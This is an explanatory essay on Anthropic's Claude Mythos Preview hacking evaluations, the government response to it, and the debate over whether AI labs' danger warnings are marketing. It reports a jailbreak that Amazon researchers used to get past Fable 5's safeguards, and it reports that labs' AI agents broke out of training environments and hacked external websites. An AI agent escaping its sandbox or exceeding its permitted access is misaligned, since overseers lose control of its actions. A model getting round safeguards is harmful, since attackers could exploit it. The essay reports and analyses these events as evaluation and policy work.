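The figure of "thousands" was partly an estimate. Outside contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from those reports to the rest, and wrote that they could not be certain the remaining flaws were as serious as the model had rated them. The announcement gave the figure without that caveat. Anthropic sent its contractors the flaws it had ranked as most severe, so the unchecked reports may be less reliable.

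One of the three flaws that the announcement showcased was a 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Finding it was impressive, because automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. But according to the technical post, the flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed, and describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes, or short digital fingerprints, of the unreleased reports. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then, readers cannot judge whether the flaw was serious.

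Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block dangerous requests. Its researchers later said the model's ability to build exploits was a main reason for the decision. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

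### The sceptics' case

Calling a product too powerful to sell is also good advertising, and critics often say that AI companies' warnings are marketing. Project Glasswing benefited Anthropic commercially by introducing some 50 large organisations to a model they would have to pay for once their free credits ran out. The price was then $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

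Critics had better evidence from other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the security startup AISLE got small, freely available models to recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it in a large program, so AISLE's result doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws themselves. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier cited an analysis that is harder to dismiss, in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well as the leading ones but needed more help from its user. If so, an expert could already get comparable results for less money, and Mythos Preview mainly reduced how much expertise was needed.

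The most awkward result for Anthropic came from curl, a data-transfer library that is among the most heavily audited in the world. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and reported four others that turned out to be false. Curl's lead maintainer said he saw "no evidence" that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

Several AI scanners had already checked curl, however, so there may have been little left to find. The result is good evidence that earlier tools were strong, which weakens the idea of a sudden leap in finding flaws. It is weaker evidence of how Mythos Preview would do on ordinary software that nobody has searched so thoroughly, and almost no evidence about building exploits.

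Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that OpenAI had released it to the public without causing a catastrophe. That argument depends on which version of Mythos Preview the tests measured.

### The British tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, designed and ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, so they are the best independent evidence from the first weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of tests.

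One test was a set of separate puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

The other was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

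The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The network had no security staff watching it and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

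Sceptics were right to stress these limits, but the result still matters because many real organisations are small and badly defended. The limits also applied to every model AISI tested, so they can't explain why Mythos Preview got further than the others.

In May, the AI Security Institute published a second round of results, using a newer version of the model, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The results included a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. The earlier version had failed to complete it.

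| Model | Company network completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

The increase from three successes to six could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is somewhat stronger, because no model had completed that simulation before.

Like METR, AISI tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, but it uses security tasks and an 80 percent reliability threshold. In February it had calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a faster trend or a one-off jump. Its tests had also become too easy. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

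### Two models with one name

Much of the argument about GPT-5.5 came from confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI calls them "early", an internal version from before the launch, and "April", the stronger version that Project Glasswing's members received. Some testers had measured the early version. The dates add to the confusion, because AISI's April results came from the early version and its May results from the "April" version.

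The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported this finding from AISI, and Schneier added that anyone could use the OpenAI model. Sceptics could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated. People worried about cyberattacks could conclude from the same comparison that OpenAI was already selling a model as dangerous as the one Anthropic was withholding. Both conclusions were about a weaker model than the one Glasswing's members had. The April version's scores did not refute the sceptics' original comparison, which was correct for the version that AISI had tested.

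Several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models added to the confusion. They were so easy that both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

AISI's comparison established that Anthropic was not the only company whose model had these hacking abilities. Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) quotes the institute describing them as probably a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, coding and working independently, rather than "a breakthrough specific to one model". Carlini and colleagues had made a similar point in April, saying that they had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking and expected other models to catch up. AISI's finding counts against press coverage that treated Mythos as unique, but it supports Anthropic's forecast that the ability would spread.

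### Seven months ahead, with a caveat

In its review, published on June 11, Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain, but both intervals lie entirely above the trend.

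Some of this evidence is less independent than AISI's. Epoch AI notes that much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from AISI's simulations and the benchmarks ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic co-developed SCONE-bench and that its staff ran Mythos Preview on all three benchmarks. University researchers led the design of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and ExploitBench's designers checked the records of Anthropic's runs.

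ExploitBench is the most convincing of the three. It tests models on 41 already fixed flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, with the usual defences switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. The only other model on the public scoreboard to gain full control did so in two, using its own special software. In ExploitGym's main test, with most defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. That result is hard to attribute to a generous choice of test, though more than 80 percent of the tasks remained unsolved. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 65 percent of these flaws are exploitable, which would put the model's success rate on those at about 27 percent.

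It is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major organisations and found about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and about 3.6 times in May. The increase could reflect the new model's ability, the huge amount of searching that Project Glasswing paid for, or both. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give an old and a new model the same software and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws. Epoch AI found no public benchmark hard enough for this comparison.

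Companies that used the model gave favourable reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto sells security products and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so its praise deserves some caution. Cloudflare and curl's maintainers both reported few false alarms, which is useful because people have to check every report before fixing anything.

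Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding flaws and building exploits. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not "just hype", but its review supports a narrower claim. The review supports a large advance in building exploits and a gain of unknown size in finding flaws, which earlier models already did very well.

### Warnings to the banks

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury to discuss the risks from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was somewhat less dramatic than the headline suggests. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, later confirmed that its purpose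 was to make sure the banks knew about the risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

AISI had not yet published anything. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's abilities with American officials, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said the meeting was "undoubtedly" a result of those talks. Officials may have seen private demonstrations, but there is no public evidence that they had tested the model themselves. The warning was most likely based on what the company told them.

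That was a reasonable basis for what they did. Telling banks to check their defences takes little effort and would be good advice even if Anthropic had exaggerated. The banks could also check Anthropic's claims themselves, and Wall Street firms had started testing Mythos internally by the end of that week, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

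British regulators responded within days. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that by April 12 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre about weaknesses that the model might expose in critical systems. Ten days later, a group convened by the Bank of England that included the banks themselves announced that the financial industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

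On May 15 the three authorities issued a joint statement. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) summarises it as warning that current frontier models already exceeded a skilled human practitioner's cyber abilities, and worked faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. By then British officials had AISI's results and no longer had to rely on Anthropic's claims. The statement's wording was still broader than AISI's, which had said nothing definite about well-defended systems, and large banks are presumably among the better-defended targets. The statement imposed no new duties, and the FCA described it as a note "not intended to introduce new expectations". The Bank of England's governor also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, on the weaknesses the model had found, so the company remained an important source of information.

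### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 after withdrawing an earlier version over fears that it would make American AI companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate within the administration between people worried about cyberattacks and those worried about holding the industry back.

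The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names neither Anthropic nor Mythos. It gave agencies 60 days to set up three things:

- a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities
- a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models qualify
- a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them

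The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

The government was planning to measure models' abilities itself, which is a better response to an untested claim than believing or dismissing it. The testing would work equally well if Anthropic had overstated what Mythos could do. But developers can refuse to take part, and the public will not see the results. Anthropic was also more involved than an ordinary company facing new rules. It said at the end of June that it had worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach.

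### Two models withdrawn

In late May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Less than three weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, a model at Mythos Preview's level, went on general sale with safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking abilities.

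Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and sells access to Anthropic's models. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

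In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Reuters, as cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

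Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to demonstrate an exploit for one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the examples were ordinary, although Anthropic had an interest in that result. The tests don't show whether the same trick could have unlocked something more dangerous. Anthropic says it could not have, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

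The basis for the Commerce Department's decision is still unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to.

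The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so it may have had evidence of its own. But Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts gave it no obvious reason to withdraw the model. The timing suggests that Amazon's report was the trigger. On June 18 the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking the department how it had evaluated the models and how it distinguished them from others.

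The legal basis was just as uncertain. Export controls normally apply to goods, software or technical information that leaves the country, but customers sent requests to a model that stayed on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

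Mayer Brown thought the department's fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis in the public record, because of the models' reported offensive abilities. Anthropic had written much of that record. It wanted officials to believe both that the underlying model was exceptionally dangerous and that safeguards made the public version safe. By June, AISI and others had published evidence of the danger, but the public evidence for the safeguards came mostly from Anthropic's own summaries of tests. An official who believed the April announcement had reason to be alarmed by reports of even a minor way around the safeguards.

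### How the models came back

The department relaxed the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote in a letter that the department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong people and judged the safeguards appropriate, and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on future releases. The same day, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

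On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the June 12 controls, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was back on sale on July 1. The approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other Glasswing partners.

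By this stage officials had evidence beyond anyone's claims. They had reviewed Amazon's report with both companies, and CAISI had tested the safeguards. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refused more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for official testing and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. The public can't tell how much the filter and the promises each influenced the department. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

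The June order described early access as voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure.

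## Whether AI companies' danger warnings are marketing

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics said the decision was advertising. Researchers had accused OpenAI of the same thing in 2019. By September 2026 the chief executives of both companies were warning that their most advanced models were dangerous, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The blogger Scott Alexander sets out three versions of the accusation, and rejects them all, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026):

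- Warnings advertise power, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business.
- Warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is doing now.
- Warnings lead to rules that only a few large companies can satisfy, which shuts out their competitors.

Alexander makes a good case that some of the people giving the warnings believe them. But a sincere warning can also be profitable, so the charge that the warnings are insincere and the charge that companies profit from them need to be tested separately.

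### OpenAI's GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) described the company's fear that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI therefore kept the full model private and released a much smaller one.

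OpenAI hedged this warning heavily. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. It also admitted GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But the company had briefed selected journalists in advance, according to The Next Web, and on announcement day they published a string of stories about an AI too dangerous to release.

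When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, many language researchers thought it was seeking publicity. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model that the same team had published months before. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) thought these critics underestimated the importance of showing that something can be done. He was less sure about withholding the model. He estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but many of the people trying to defend against one could not.

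OpenAI then released the model in stages. Its size is given in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could help people produce deceptive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
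| November 5 | 1.5 billion (full model) | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Some of the fears had a factual basis. In research that OpenAI cited in August, 72 percent of one group of readers found hand-picked GPT-2 news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November, however, OpenAI had found that readers rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than that of the version already available (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72).

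The lack of misuse is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was describing months when most people could get only the smaller versions. The company also conceded that it could not know of every threat. Still, the precaution seems to have achieved little. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, said the work was too easy to copy for a staged release to be much use, though it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had adopted a staged release, applauded the intention but questioned the fanfare.

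OpenAI's decision to hold back a language model in 2019 can't show whether it was being cautious or seeking attention, because either motive would have led it to do much the same thing. OpenAI had no language model on sale at the time, so it gave up almost no revenue by holding one back. Three of the seven people who wrote the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. By contrast, Anthropic had paying customers who wanted better models when it held back Mythos Preview in 2026.

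### Do warnings sell the product?

The timing of Anthropic's warnings gives critics their best argument. In June 2026 the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". On September 12 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to "pace the frontier". The share offering followed on November 19. It was the largest in history, raising more than $81 billion and valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

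Shortly before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the companies used the attention to his resignation to promote their own safety work and present themselves as the industry's cautious leaders, at a time when they needed new capital.

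A company can also cite the same AI ability in a warning and in a sales pitch. Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, accuses Anthropic of presenting that prospect to investors as a core advantage.

How well a warning works as an advertisement depends on its subject. A warning that a model finds security flaws experts miss describes something a bank would pay for, while a warning that a model may escape its developer's control describes a defect. The warnings of 2026 included both kinds, and some of the defects were real. ABC News reports that in the preceding months, leading labs' AI agents had broken out of the companies' training environments and hacked external websites, which are incidents a marketing department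 would not choose to publicise.

Alexander's main reply is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

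Alexander describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. This barely weakens the argument, since he left partly to criticise the industry freely. A bigger limitation is that people who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and those who worry most about those effects may be more likely to answer a survey.

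The survey makes it hard to believe that companies invented the fear of extinction to sell software, but it can't confirm a company's warning about a particular model. A researcher may think that AI could eventually kill everyone and also that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities in April.

His other reply is that company leaders voiced these fears before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing labs could be persuaded to cooperate on safety. This is strong evidence that he didn't make up his views for the share offering, but it isn't evidence about colleagues with different priorities. Also in 2017, Page Hedley, an adviser whom Amodei had hired, proposed a coalition of labs to avert an arms race. Hedley recalls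 that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

### What the warnings cost

A warning alone is poor evidence of sincerity, just as the executives' forecasts were poor evidence of human-level AI. An act that costs the company money is better evidence, because an insincere company would be less likely to do it. The possible costs in these cases vary a great deal:

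- **Withholding a model.** Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales at Mythos Preview's level, though Project Glasswing brought it potential customers.
- **Political hostility.** Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, but the Commerce Department had already forced two of its models offline that June.
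- **Calling for a slowdown.** Four leading companies endorsed a possible pause in September, and global markets dipped the next Monday, according to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. Investors evidently did not hear the proposal as good news for the industry.
- **Actually slowing down.** TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out on September 16 that no company had named a model that would arrive later as a result. Later that month an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause of a few days would cost OpenAI little, whereas a pause of several months could cost it its position in the race.

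Individuals have taken some of the clearest losses. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing put about $2 million of his shares at risk. Coxon probably gave up millions. Their resignations show that some people inside the labs really were alarmed, but both men were accusing their former employers, so they can't vouch for what those employers believe.

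Signing a petition is a much smaller commitment, but a July 2026 petition is still informative because of who signed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown. Many of them did not work in marketing, which makes it less likely that the warnings were just a marketing campaign.

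Investors can accept all this and still see a commercial benefit. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere in his September essay and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Evidence of Amodei's sincerity does not rebut Baker's point, because Baker already accepts that he is sincere.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the September warnings had diverted attention from existing dangers, such as military AI, which is already being used to kill people. Attention to a possible future catastrophe also spares companies some awkward questions about surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres.

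In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues break down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. Critics reach this conclusion because they believe such talk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future.

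Swoboda and colleagues find the causal claims unproven. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, when warnings of extinction were also spreading, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both. They also point out that a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk was signed not only by executives but also by academics, politicians and others who did not share their financial interests. Even if the warnings did bring in more money, some of it could go towards fixing present problems. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves. The paper shows that critics haven't established that the warnings distract people, but it doesn't rule out that they do.

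*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether the warnings affect ordinary people in this way. Its three survey experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate problems or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how serious they would be.

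The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually taken to mean that chance is unlikely to explain the result.

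| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought the immediate harms would be, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, so it was probably due to chance, but the abstract's unqualified statement that the headlines did not diminish concern is still slightly too strong. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

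These experiments are good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. They are weaker evidence about a newspaper's front page or a legislature's timetable, where space for one subject leaves less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. The participants also answered right after reading news headlines, so nobody knows whether months of warnings from chief executives would have the same effect.

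Lawmakers' record doesn't support a strong version of the charge either. European negotiators added duties for the most powerful models to the AI Act in 2023, while fears about advanced AI were rising, and the same law bans emotion recognition at work and in schools. In September 2026, the companies endorsed a possible pause after a series of hacking incidents. Shoker's complaint about military AI is harder to dismiss. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now seek it, and warnings about superintelligence do nothing to restrain them.

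### Do warnings shut out competitors?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, calls the push for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the rules it wants from its regulators. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Olson writes that the losers might be the many American companies that save money by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Chinese startups make most of the best ones. China is unlikely to join a voluntary pause, so enforcing one could mean restricting those models. Their users would then have to buy from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

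The choice of inspectors could also favour the leading labs. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator, but sceptics point to financial and personal ties between the two organisations. Competitors would have reason to object if a body close to one lab decided whether the others could release their models.

Some of those making this case also have a financial interest in it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Mistral, which criticised "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe", sells open-weight models. Jensen Huang, who supports open models, is chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them.

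On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's report that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

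A company that wanted to keep competitors out would not write this draft, because a start-up could release a new model without a regulator's permission and officials would struggle to stop it. The bill is more consistent with a company's ordinary preference for one light national law over several stricter state ones. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings, because a court case is a slow way to stop a model that might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic might have been offering what it thought Congress would pass, or it might have feared giving officials too much power after they withdrew its own models in June. Its alarm could be sincere in either case, but the draft gives critics good reason to read a company's proposals as closely as its essays.

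Alexander adds that these supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". If Anthropic and OpenAI were hoping to frighten the government into protecting them, they had made little progress by September. President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But companies often pursue bad strategies, so the lack of success doesn't show that nobody tried this one.

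Olson reports that most people agree AI needs oversight, but that few trust the companies, or the safety groups close to them, to shape it. He describes mainly officials, investors and business leaders, so his article does not measure public opinion. Their distrust could delay independent testing, which would help show whether the companies' warnings are true.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed it.

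The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute have spent years warning about advanced AI. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres is a prominent critic of the intellectual tradition behind fears of human extinction from AI. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who argued that governments should not wait for proof of harm before acting, also signed. A few signatories have commercial interests, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

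Verdon and Soares can both sign because the wording reports what Anthropic warns about without endorsing it. The list of signatories therefore doesn't show how many experts believe the danger is real. The organisers clearly believe it is. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, described the threat as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". By his account, the sincerity of Anthropic's leaders is part of the problem.

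Many of Anthropic's fiercest critics want governments to take the danger more seriously than the company does. This undercuts the simplest form of the marketing theory, which holds that the danger is a sales pitch and sensible people should ignore it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute as a split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

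The signatories do accuse Anthropic of marketing, saying it uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. But that branding promotes the claim that Anthropic can be trusted with AI, which is separate from the claim that AI is dangerous and much more useful to a business. Hinton, the surveyed academics and the 2013 debate are all relevant to whether AI is dangerous, but they don't help to show that Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

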